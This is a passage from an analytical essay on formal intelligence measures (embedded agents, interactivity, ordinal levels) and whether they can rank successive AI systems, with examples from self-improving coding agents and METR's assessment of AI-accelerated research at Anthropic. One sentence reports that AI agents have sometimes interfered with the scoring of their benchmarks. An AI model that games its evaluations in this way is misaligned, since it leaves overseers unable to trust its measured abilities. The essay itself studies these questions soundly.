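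V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The symbols now have these meanings:

- πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, including code, memory and sensor data.
- ρ gives the probability of each possible πₜ, given everything that part of the world contained before.
- u gives the whole sequence so far a utility between 0 and 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step t, and all the weights add up to 1.
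- V is the expected total of weighted utility still to come.

An agent's score is V(π₁), the value of its first program. Suppose each of 100 cycles has weight 1/100, and u is 1 in each cycle where the answer is correct. If the environment changes every 0 in the program's text to a 1 after cycle 20, V is 0.2 for "output 0" and 1 for "output the observation times 0".

The best agent is the initial program of at most l̃ bits with the highest V. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long, because nothing is known about the environment at the start. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the largest number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the initial program, which may later grow to any size the environment allows. The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

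### A pattern with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The first program is a square of cells (100 by 100 if l̃ is 10,000 bits), and the cells around it can start in any state. Some critical pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise.

Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside and destroy the heart. The best first program is the one whose heart survives for the greatest expected number of steps. This program may have to detect gliders, learn where they come from and avoid them. The heart may also drift away from its original cells. The utility function need not appear anywhere in the square, so a pattern can score well on survival without containing any description of survival as a goal.

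How much skill this takes depends entirely on ρ. In the Game of Life, a block of four live cells never changes by itself. If the heart is such a block and the rest of the grid is empty, it lasts forever, so a program consisting only of the block gets the highest possible score. If gliders have a 1% chance of destroying the block at each step, it lasts 100 steps on average. A pattern that could deflect nine out of ten gliders would last 1,000 steps on average.

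Υ limits the credit for easy success by adding up results from a wide range of environments. In Orseau and Ring's measure, that limit depends on the choice of ρ. They suggest a universal mixture of environments, like the one behind Υ, but biased with all the knowledge that people have or consider relevant. They would also accept an accurate model of the real world, though they think it less realistic to assume that anyone has one.

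### Whether a later stage has its own score

The self-improvement premise requires a value for every system in a chain, a common scale, a fact about what each system can create, and a link between that ability and the value. V(π₁) is the value of the starting program. The formula also contains V(π₁…πₜ) for later steps, but this is the expected utility still to come, which shrinks as less weight remains. In the example with the edited text, the second program turns into P1 after 20 cycles. Its V falls from 1 to 0.8 over those cycles because they carry a fifth of the total weight. V also depends on the whole sequence, so two identical programs with different pasts can have different values.

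An evaluator could instead copy the later program and score it as a first program, with the same ρ, u and γ. This puts two generations on one scale, but the gap between them then depends on how far ahead the evaluator looks. Compare P1 in environment B with the rewriter, which answers 0 for 20 cycles and then becomes P1. The rewriter loses 10 rewards on average, however long the trial lasts:

| Cycles that count | Rewriter's score in B | P1's score in B | P1's lead |
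|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1% |

A program that will soon produce a better one is valued almost as highly as the better one, provided the evaluation covers a long enough period. The same is true if it builds a successor and u counts what the successor achieves. This makes sense for someone choosing which program to start, but it is awkward for Chalmers's argument, which requires AIₙ₊₁ to exceed AIₙ by a significant amount. The faster and more reliably AIₙ produces its successor, the smaller the difference between them becomes.

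Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, assigns a value to later stages more directly. Here πₜ is a "mind-state", an encoding of everything going on in a brain at one moment, and ρ is the probability that a computer running a random program would output a given sequence of mind-states, conditional on the present mind-state, a. No other knowledge is needed because a already contains everything the agent knows. The resulting value, V(a), requires neither a first program nor a record of the past.

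However, V(a) is a weighted sum of the utilities of all mind-states b, with weights roughly proportional to 2^(−K(b|a)), where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that turns a into b. The sum therefore gives the most weight to a itself and the states most similar to it. Since Leuenberger defines utility as pleasure minus suffering, a happy agent of low intelligence could score higher than an unhappy agent of high intelligence. Each stage also has its own ρ, so the values of two stages are hard to compare. Leuenberger designed the formula for questions about teleportation, mind uploading and the ethics of exploiting AI, and it suits those questions better than it suits ranking machines.

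Orseau and Ring's measure is better for assessing what a system can create. A program that lists all possible programs would have the highest creation capacity if it had unlimited time. In an embedded model, it has only the time and hardware that its world provides, and ρ gives the probability that a better program appears within those limits.

But ρ doesn't distinguish what a program creates from what would have happened anyway. If a programmer is going to install P1 after 20 cycles whatever the memory contains, P1 is as certain to follow a blank memory as it is to follow P0. To credit P0 with creating P1, an evaluator would have to show that P1 is more likely after P0 than after a blank memory. The definition also doesn't imply that programs with a high V are good at creating other programs. Whether they are depends on ρ and u.

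### Where a stage ends

Comparing AI₁ with AI₂ also requires specifying which part of the world is AI₂. Orseau and Ring point out that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear as soon as the two begin to interact. They describe πₜ at later steps as a "window" onto the part of the environment that determines the utility. The window can follow the heart as it drifts, or it can cover the entire environment, as when the utility function counts the live cells on the whole grid.

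Suppose AI₁ writes AI₂ onto a second computer. If the window still covers only the first computer, πₜ does not include AI₂. If it covers both computers, it includes both programs, and the value is for the pair. If it covers the whole world, it also includes the programmers.

Orseau and Ring ask who the agent is, where its boundary lies, and what it means for the agent to live or die. They don't answer these questions, but they suggest that the first program, the utility function or the weights γ might define its identity. The number of generations in a chain depends on which of these defines the agent. If the first program does, every rewritten version is a different agent and needs its own score. If the utility function does, AI₁ and all successors that serve the same utility function are one agent with one score, so there are no generations to compare.

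They add that only whatever defines the first program, such as its programmers, makes a genuine choice, since the environment computes everything after that. But the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions. By the same reasoning, "AI₁ created AI₂" and "an environment that contained AI₁ went on to contain AI₂" describe the same events, and the formula uses only the second description.

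In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system achieves per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The agent's boundary is the smallest one that maximizes this efficiency. Fagan counts as work only the difference from what would have happened with a passive boundary, so a block of cells that just sits on an empty grid would count as doing no work.

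The framework is speculative and extends to quantum measurement and gravity. Even if it works, the best boundary between agent and environment may move when a system rewrites itself, and a less capable system can rank above a more capable one by using its information more efficiently.

### What goes into ρ

Orseau and Ring's formula puts everything specific about the world into ρ, and they admit that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) calls the framework elegant and says that because it makes few assumptions, it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way for the agent to evolve. But the framework has no method for calculating ρ's values, so Hibbard concludes that it can't be the basis for solving the problems of embedded agents.

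Hibbard instead proposes an agent that learns a model of its own performance. An agent with limited computing power can't work out what it would calculate if it had more, so it calculates the value of what followed each of its past actions and learns to predict such values from actions. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value. If additional memory has improved its results before, the agent can predict that more memory will improve them again. Hibbard compares this to computer chess, where programmers can use an approximate relation between search depth and Elo rating to predict the strength of an improved program before they build it.

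This approach produces numbers, whereas ρ is only a placeholder. However, it extrapolates from improvements the agent has already made, and an intelligence explosion might soon involve improvements unlike any of those. It is also a way for an agent to choose its actions and doesn't give an outsider a score for ranking two agents.

In a related criticism, Soares (2015) argues in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that Orseau and Ring's definition does little to explain how an agent should learn about a world that contains and computes it, which Soares considers the open problem. The definition requires someone to supply a ρ that already describes our beliefs about that world.

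This is a less serious objection to a measure than it sounds, because a score doesn't have to explain how agents learn, and Υ also depends on weights chosen in advance. But Legg and Hutter's weights follow from the choice of a reference machine, and no choice of ρ is equally neutral. Soares points out that almost no computable environment contains any given agent. In nearly all of them, nothing would run the bits of π₁ as a program. A universal mixture without added knowledge would therefore mostly score how simple processes continue a string of bits, regardless of what those bits would do on a computer. To score π₁ as a program, ρ must already include the hardware that runs it, and Soares says it has proved difficult to define what it means for an environment to embed an algorithm.

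Soares's "Heating Up" game shows why an embedded measure is appealing and how much ρ must contain. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box and take all ten. If the box detects too much heat from the agent, it destroys the prizes. Υ cannot represent this game, because the heat is not an action.

Orseau and Ring's framework can represent it. Suppose only the final step counts, and u at that step is the share of the ten prizes the agent has taken. A program that takes one prize scores 0.1, and one that calculates at full speed and overheats scores 0. A program that spreads the calculation over more time might stay cool and score 1. To find out whether it would, the evaluator needs a ρ that correctly describes how this computer heats and cools.

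Soares also asks how to identify what an agent "could have done". If a deterministic program in a deterministic world takes one prize, it is unclear what "it could have cracked the box" means. Orseau and Ring's evaluator can avoid this question by comparing different first programs instead of different actions by the same program.

The utility function is also hard to define. Soares imagines scoring agents by how much diamond they create, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Someone then has to find those atoms in the raw state of a simulated world, whose physics may not match the theory in which the goal was written. The heart in the Game of Life avoids this problem because its definition refers directly to cells. A utility function for a real AI system would have to pick out what is valued in whatever form the world takes after many rewrites.

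Wyeth and Hutter are the most sceptical. To them, the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they are not convinced it is "a useful theory of intelligence". The formula supports their doubt, since nothing in it requires π₁ to be a program. Given ρ and u, it would also assign a value to a rock or a bank balance. The agent that maximises Υ is AIXI, whose description explains how it learns and plans, whereas the embedded measure describes its best agent only as the string of bits with the best consequences.

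Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI partly because an algorithm can approximate it more closely the longer the algorithm runs. Orseau and Ring offer no comparable algorithm for their framework. They grant that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations. For general AI, they think it matters more that agents can die and depend on the world for their computation.

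They also say that their equation precisely represents the goal of people who try to build general AI. It does in the sense that these people want to start the program with the best expected results. But anyone could have agreed to that before seeing the equation, and the equation doesn't help them recognise such a program.

### Programs and the hardware that runs them

The need to include hardware in ρ is related to a broader critique of "computational dualism", which means treating software as if it had abilities apart from any machine. Suppose a computer swaps 0 and 1 whenever it sends an answer. P0 then always answers 1, which earns nothing in A and half the rewards in B, for a total score of 0.167. P1 always gives the wrong answer and scores 0, so P0 is better than P1 on this computer. According to the critique, a claim about how a superintelligent program would behave is incomplete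 until someone specifies the machine that interprets the program.

This critique has little force against Υ as a score for a complete system. Υ depends on the answers that reach the environment, so the text of P1 implements a different policy on the swapping computer. The critique is more damaging to the idea that AIXI is optimal by a neutral standard, because the reference machine that determines each environment's complexity is also an interpreter, and a different one would change the environments' weights.

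The measure that accompanies this critique describes an agent's body and its surroundings in the same terms, as relations between basic states of the environment. A body has a "vocabulary", the set of distinctions it can make. Intelligence is the ability to generalise from examples of a task to the rest of it. The best rule that fits the examples is the "weakest", the one compatible with the most possible statements in the vocabulary. If all tasks are equally likely, this rule is the most likely to be correct for the whole task. Occam's razor would favour the shortest rule instead, but a rule's length depends on the language it is written in.

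On this account, a system can improve by finding a weaker rule or by changing its body, which also changes its vocabulary. This includes hardware upgrades, which Υ leaves out. To compare vocabularies, the theory uses the difference in weakness between the weakest and strongest correct rules for a task. But beyond a certain point, a larger vocabulary can increase this difference without providing a better rule. A series of machines could therefore score steadily higher while their ability stayed the same. The measure also applies to one task at a time, so it doesn't give a single value for general ability.

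The theory includes an upper bound on intelligent behaviour, and its conclusion is that general AI will be safer, but more limited, than people have supposed. The bound alone doesn't support this conclusion because, like the ceiling on Υ, it doesn't establish how far below the limit humans are.

### An environment that simulates the agent

In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski and colleagues treat the environment as a computation that simulates the agent as one small part of itself. They remark that Orseau and Ring's work on embedded agents did not consider the problem of learning with limited capacity, and they propose a measure for it called interactivity:

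I = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "future" is the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs over some number of coming steps, and "past" is the sequence so far. The first term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future with no input. The second is the length of the shortest program that produces it with the past as input. Interactivity is high if an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past.

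The toy programs show that interactivity does not measure success. When P0 runs in A, its future is a row of zeros, which is simple with or without the past, so its interactivity is close to 0. When P1 runs in B, its future consists of random bits and copies of them. The past barely helps to predict random bits, so P1's interactivity is also close to 0, even though P1 earns every reward.

Lewandowski and colleagues propose, as a thesis they call speculative, that interactivity measures the capability for continually adaptive behaviour. A machine that keeps repeating the same 1,000 random bits is a reason to doubt this. After the first round, its next 1,000 bits are complex in themselves but entirely predictable from the past, so its interactivity is about 1,000 bits even though it never adapts to anything.

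Lewandowski and colleagues' practical version of the measure avoids this problem. It compares the errors of two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one frozen at its present state and one that keeps learning. The agent scores well if learning reduces the errors, and an agent that stops learning scores 0. They prove that the highest score an agent can reach is limited by its capacity and increases with it.

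In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions. It has to keep behaving in ways that its predictor can learn but has not learned yet. The experiment compared two types of deep neural network for choosing actions. Linear networks sustained their interactivity and produced slowly changing waves of actions. Networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, soon collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot.

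An evaluator can calculate interactivity from any point in an agent's life, so a later stage gets its own score, and more capacity can raise that score. But nothing in the paper connects interactivity with the ability to design other agents. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could learn any behaviour with equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns rewards. Their experiment doesn't test this because its only task is self-prediction.

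### Which computations the universe runs

Wyeth and Hutter mention infra-Bayesian physicalism as a more extreme departure from AIXI. In this theory, an agent is a computation and is located wherever the universe runs it, so defining the agent doesn't require drawing a boundary around a computer.

A hypothesis in this theory connects the possible states of the world with the possible outputs of programs. There is evidence that the universe runs a program only if the world would look different for different outputs, because something in the world must then reflect the output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The difference is 0.7, so in this theory the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. The probability could be higher because a closer look at the world might reveal more computations.

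An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one. Ordinary Bayesian learning works best when one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely, which is impossible for an agent smaller than the world.

To score an agent, an evaluator first chooses a prior over hypotheses and a loss function, which says how bad it is for the universe to run some computations and not others. The evaluator calculates the agent's expected loss, then repeats the calculation for policies drawn at random from a baseline distribution. The score is

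g = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well)

g is 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, and 20 if about one in a million does. The theory's developers expect agents with arbitrarily high scores to exist, so this scale lacks the ceiling that limits Υ.

Because g is a function of source code, AI₂ has its own score if someone can identify its code. A program that rewrites itself presumably remains a single computation, since the original code and the inputs determine everything the later versions do. If a programmer replaces the code, the universe stops running the original program. The theory would then distinguish changes made from inside from those made from outside, without defining where the agent's body ends.

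Comparing two generations is harder because the evaluator compares each program with random policies in that program's own position. If AI₁ runs on one computer and AI₂ on a thousand, the random policies in AI₂'s position also control a thousand computers. A system could therefore gain a great deal of power without any increase in g, which measures how well it uses its position.

The theory also restricts which goals an evaluator can use. The loss must never go down when the universe runs fewer computations. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst outcome, and for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing is worse than death. People can easily imagine outcomes worse than either. The theory's developers consider this the most serious objection to it, and every solution they know of has strange consequences. The restriction also means that g can't score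 an agent on how well it prevents a computation, such as a simulation of someone in pain.

The choice of prior is another open problem. As with ρ, people who choose different priors could disagree about whether AI₂ scores higher than AI₁.

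## Measuring a successor as a new agent

If P0 writes P1 onto a second computer and then carries on as before, there are two machines. The first still follows P0 and scores 0.833, and the second follows P1 and scores 1. A tester can take the second computer away and give it a fresh test. The rewriter also needed a fresh test, but the tester had to choose when one stage ended and the next began, and how much of the running program's memory to copy. The tester doesn't have to make these choices for a successor, because it begins at a definite moment with whatever its designer put into it.

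Measuring a successor as a new agent makes two requirements of Chalmers's argument easier to meet. Each generation has its own policy, and Υ puts all of these policies on one scale. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* presents Υ as a measure for "arbitrary machines", which include machines built by other machines. The world can still alter a successor's code, but Υ has the same difficulty with any program.

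Υ gives an agent some credit for building things, because its sum includes environments that run the bits the agent sends as a program and reward the agent according to how well the program does. Such an environment is computable if it stops any program that exceeds a time limit.

Environment D is a very small workshop. In its first cycle it shows a 0, gives no reward and waits for an action. If the action is 0, D runs P0 in a simulation of B for the remaining 99 cycles and passes the rewards on to the agent. If the action is 1, it runs P1 there instead. Suppose D has a complexity of 3, so the normalised weights of A, B and D are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. P0 and P1 both answer the opening 0 with a 0, so both build P0. Another program, the builder, always outputs 1 in its first cycle and repeats the observation after that.

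| Program | Value in A (weight 4/7) | Value in B (weight 2/7) | Value in D (weight 1/7) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.785 |
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.928 |
| Builder | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.991 |

The builder loses a little in A and B, where opening with a 1 can be a mistake, but gains more than that in D. However, P1 scores 18% higher than P0 although the program it builds is exactly as bad, so Υ can increase without any increase in scores from the environments that test building.

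### The best system an agent can create

Let Υ′(x) be the highest Υ among the systems that x can create. Υ′ is Chalmers's creation capacity with Υ as the measure. For Υ to track Υ′ strictly, a 10% rise in Υ would always have to come with a rise of at least 10% in Υ′. This is hard to guarantee because Υ(x) depends only on x's policy and covers every admitted environment, while Υ′(x) depends on what x can do in the one world where it exists, with the tools, time and hardware it has there.

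Suppose two computers, X and Y, follow the same policy of writing out all possible programs in order of length, testing each one and keeping the best. X tests 1,000 programs a second and Y tests one. Υ counts cycles instead of seconds, so both computers have the same Υ. In their programming language, the shortest version of P0 takes 12 bits and the shortest version of P1 takes 20. No program under 20 bits does better than P0.

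Now give each computer one day. Y can test 86,400 programs, enough to cover every program of up to 15 bits, so the best it can build is P0. X can test 86.4 million, which covers every program of up to 25 bits, so it finds P1. Υ′ is 0.833 for Y and 1 for X. (X's extra speed also buys less than one might expect. It is a thousand times as fast but reaches only ten bits further, because each additional bit doubles the number of programs.)

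Equipment matters as much as speed. Without a disk or a network connection, X could find P1 and have nowhere to put it. Chalmers makes a related point about raw materials in his reply to commentators, where he answers Selmer Bringsjord's objection that ordinary computers can never create a machine that can compute things they cannot. Chalmers says this is true only when a system creates from its internal resources plus digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, a system that can observe and manipulate them might build such a machine from them. Whether or not such processes exist, his reply implies that a system's capacity to create depends on what the world contains as well as on its program.

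One could remove this dependence by fixing a standard workshop, W, with set tools and a set number of cycles. W would score whatever program the agent submits, using a practical test like the one Legg and Veness built. W is then an ordinary environment, and the expected score of the agent's successor is V(π, W), a single term in the sum that defines Υ. Tracking then means that this term rises at least in proportion whenever the whole sum rises. The definition of Υ does not guarantee this, and the step from P0 to P1 violates it in D.

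A standard workshop would be useful for comparing designers. But in an intelligence explosion, each system would work with whatever chips, data and electricity it could get, and it might leave its successor a better workshop than its own. Υ′ could then grow for many generations mainly because the equipment improved, while Υ hardly changed.

### Designers that understand what they build

In the workshop, a tester judges the successor by its performance. Alexander instead proves that a designer that knows its successor's internal workings ranks above that successor on his ordinal measure.

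Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing is a name for 0. A program that prints only valid names is a name for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose names it prints. So a program that prints a name for 0 is a name for 1, a program that prints a name for 1 is a name for 2, and a program that runs forever, printing a name for every finite ordinal, is a name for ω.

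Suppose a successor knows names for 0, 1 and 2 and no others, so its level is the next ordinal, 3. A designer that knows the successor's code can write a program that prints every name the successor will ever produce. The designer also knows that the successor states only truths, so it knows that all these names are valid. The program is then a valid name for 3, and the designer's level is at least 4. The same construction works however high the successor's level is. But an agent can have a higher level than another without knowing anything about the other's code.

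Whether or not levels measure intelligence, there is no infinite chain of idealised agents in which each knows the code of the next and knows that the next is truthful, because any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends. Alexander thinks this would "disprove, or at least severely limit" an intelligence explosion even for readers who reject his measure.

That is too strong, because a chain that has to end can still be very long. An agent at level ω could design one at level 1,000, which could design one at level 999, and so on for a thousand generations. The fallback version of Chalmers's argument needs only about a hundred. For readers who reject the measure, the only remaining result is that a chain can't be infinite, and worries about AI don't depend on an infinite chain.

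The argument is weaker still because Alexander idealises his agents, which have all eternity to state what they know and neither act nor observe. To apply his results to real machines, he imagines ordering each machine to state every fact it knows in a small formal language and then cutting off its senses. A machine that falls silent or deliberately states falsehoods doesn't get a level.

With unlimited time, someone who understands a system can do nearly everything it can. A programmer who knows a chess program's code could work out all its moves with pencil and paper, but nobody would conclude that the programmer plays chess better. The theorem likewise allows a designer to outrank a successor that is faster and more useful at every task anyone will ever set.

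Alexander anticipates the objection that a successor keeps learning after it is created. He replies that at any moment it has made only finitely many observations, so one could tell the designer what they were before comparing the two. But this would compare the successor with a designer that knows more than the original did when it created the successor. The original designer may well have a lower level than the successor has since reached.

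The theorem's most doubtful assumption concerns what a designer knows about its successor. Alexander argues that a designer presumably knows its successor's code and makes sure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods, and he cites Gödel's remark that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creatures. That may hold for a program that someone writes line by line, but it describes machine learning poorly, because developers have every number inside a trained model and still can't prove that the model's statements are true. Igor Aleksander, another commentator on *The Singularity*, made a similar assumption when he objected that building a superhuman system would take complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replies that machine learning, artificial evolution and brute-force emulation of a brain might all succeed without them.

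Even a designer that works line by line can escape the theorem if it has a collaborator, because the theorem does not apply when nobody knows the whole code, as in the case of two designers with secret halves. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law, a biological principle that there cannot be an infinite chain of organisms each producing the next asexually. In a large software project, hardly anyone knows all of the code, usually for reasons other than secrecy.

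### Agents that edit their code and take a test

Designers who can't prove that a successor is better can still test it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents improve their own code and an outside benchmark scores the results. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires proofs that Zhang and colleagues consider impossible in practice.

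Each of their agents consists of a body of code and a language model that can read, write and run code. The model never changes, so the agents can improve only the code around it, such as their tools and working routines. A run starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of the 80 rounds that follow, the system picks a parent from an archive of all working agents so far, usually preferring agents with high scores and few children. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and tries to build it into its code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

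The parent stays in the archive unchanged, so each round produces a successor, although Zhang and colleagues call this self-modification. The successor gets its own score, the share of coding tasks it solves, which takes the place of Υ.

The experiments used two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench tasks require changes to existing Python projects, often across several files. Most Polyglot tasks require a solution in a single file, in one of several programming languages. The table compares the starting agent with the best agents the system found, including results with language models and benchmarks that were not used in the search.

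| Test | Starting agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent from the Polyglot search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent from the SWE-bench search | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent from the Polyglot search | 20.0% | 24.5% |

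The improvements carry over to new conditions, though unevenly. The agent from the SWE-bench search does almost as well on Polyglot as the agent from the Polyglot search, but the Polyglot agent gains only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The same code adds 10 points with o3-mini and 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the score is a property of the code and the model together.

All of these figures measure G, how well agents solve tasks, not G′, the quality of what an agent can create. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that the two are linked. They reason that better benchmark results indicate better coding, and since modifying an agent is a coding task, better coding should mean better self-modification. This assumes that G tracks G′, which is more plausible here than the same assumption is for Υ because the test closely resembles the work of improvement.

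Benchmarks don't test whether an agent can choose which problem to work on, because each task comes with a description of the problem. An agent that improves itself has to make that choice, and an excellent programmer with poor judgement could spend every round polishing a useless feature.

The experiments provide some evidence for the assumption. In one control condition, the starting agent made all the modifications, so better agents never modified their successors. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. At least some of the later agents must therefore have been better designers than the starting agent.

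That doesn't establish that an agent's own score predicts its descendants' scores. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had two ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Another control condition, which had no archive and built each agent on the latest working version, also did worse than the full system because a bad modification made later progress harder.

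Two dips in one line of descent are weak evidence either way, and chance could account for small ones. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its result on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a child that scores slightly below its parent may be just as good. The selection rule, on the other hand, biases the comparison in favor of high-scoring agents, because they get more attempts at producing a child and so more chances of a very good one, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. To separate skill from opportunity, one would have to give every agent the same number of attempts and compare the children.

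The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system of the same type, builds the distinction into its search. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides that search with a metric called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so the metric concerns how productive a whole branch of the family tree is.

In a made-up example, agent M scores 40% and its three descendants score 38%, 41% and 39%. Agent N scores 35% and its three descendants score 34%, 48% and 55%. Someone who compares the agents' own scores will continue from M, but someone who compares clade averages will prefer N, because its clade averages 43% and M's averages 39.5%. If each agent's own score were a reliable guide to its descendants' scores, a clade metric would be unnecessary.

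The clade average comes closer to G′ than an ordinary benchmark score does. But a new agent has no descendants, so the search has to use computing time to produce some before the average can indicate much about the agent's potential. A good record so far also doesn't guarantee that a branch will keep improving, as Cai and colleagues showed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, but more recent systems allow more to change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 follow-up by Zhang and others that can also edit its procedure for making modifications, and reports that performance improved in several domains. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey, changes its own tools while working on a task. Its score therefore covers the agent both before and after its rewrites, as Υ does for a self-modifying program.

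Any outside test also loses its value if the agent finds a way to interfere with the scoring, which AI agents have sometimes done.

### Whether the improving unit is an agent

It is hard to say what created the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its immediate parent wrote the last change, but the archive preserved its weaker ancestors, the selection rule allowed them to produce more descendants, and every generation used the same unchanged language model. The whole system improved over 80 rounds, but nobody benchmarked that system as an agent.

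The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raised a broader form of this difficulty in the same symposium as Bringsjord. According to Chalmers, Heylighen objected that intelligence is more than information processing and that AI may leave out a crucial part of it, embodiment. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values could act as a resource limitation, causing a supposed explosion to slow down and level off.

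Chalmers replies that if intelligence needs a body, AI can have one. His argument applies equally to a robot that lives among other intelligent systems. One could also emulate a brain's physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing power but not change the argument. The only reason Heylighen gives for expecting AI to lack values is that values require a rich environment, which an AI could also have.

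This is a good answer to the claim that machines could never be intelligent enough, but it is less helpful for measurement. If a system owes part of its ability to its body, its culture and the other systems around it, a tester who scores it alone won't measure the ability it has in those surroundings. Including the surroundings in the test produces a score for the system and its surroundings together. The AI₁ and AI₂ in Chalmers's deduction may then each be a community, and much of that community may stay the same from one generation to the next.

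The economist Robin Hanson, thinking about growth at that level, told Chalmers that his conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce enormous increases in intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that both processes are too slow. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, which would be only 90 points in 300 years, and he saw little reason to expect that within centuries culture would raise "community intelligence" as far above ours as ours is above that of mice. Both men treated a society as having a level of intelligence, but neither gave a way to measure it.

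For AI development today, the relevant community is a company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, delegates a growing share of its work to AI and that this is speeding the work up. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." For now, an organisation of researchers, computers, data and earlier models creates each new model.

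### A measurement of a whole laboratory

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to measuring such an organisation. Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they looked at the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

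METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

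The estimate is sensitive to choices in the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were included. Alternative methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

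METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In Chalmers's argument, the assessment concerns a link from G to G′ that runs through an organisation. The index serves as G for the models. If the attribution to AI is right, Anthropic can create a better next model within a given time when its researchers work with better models. The growth premise needs this sort of effect, and METR found it in the actual world, with real chips and deadlines, where Υ′ would have its value.

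The index does not measure what a model can create by itself. METR reports that AI working entirely on its own cannot yet contribute much to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The index also does not give Anthropic as an organisation an intelligence score. To test whether such a score rises with the organisation's creation capacity, someone would have to measure Anthropic separately from the models it produces.

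Whether progress was "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Suppose the index rose by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. Another index could rank all the models in the same order but halve every distance above the level reached at the end of the first year. It would show a rise of 10 points in both years, and so no acceleration. Still, if progress on some scale was steady for a long time and then sped up, something new probably happened. This is better evidence that the research process changed than that progress sped up by any particular factor.

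Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Capability depends on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, and AI mainly speeds up improvements to the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they supplied two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

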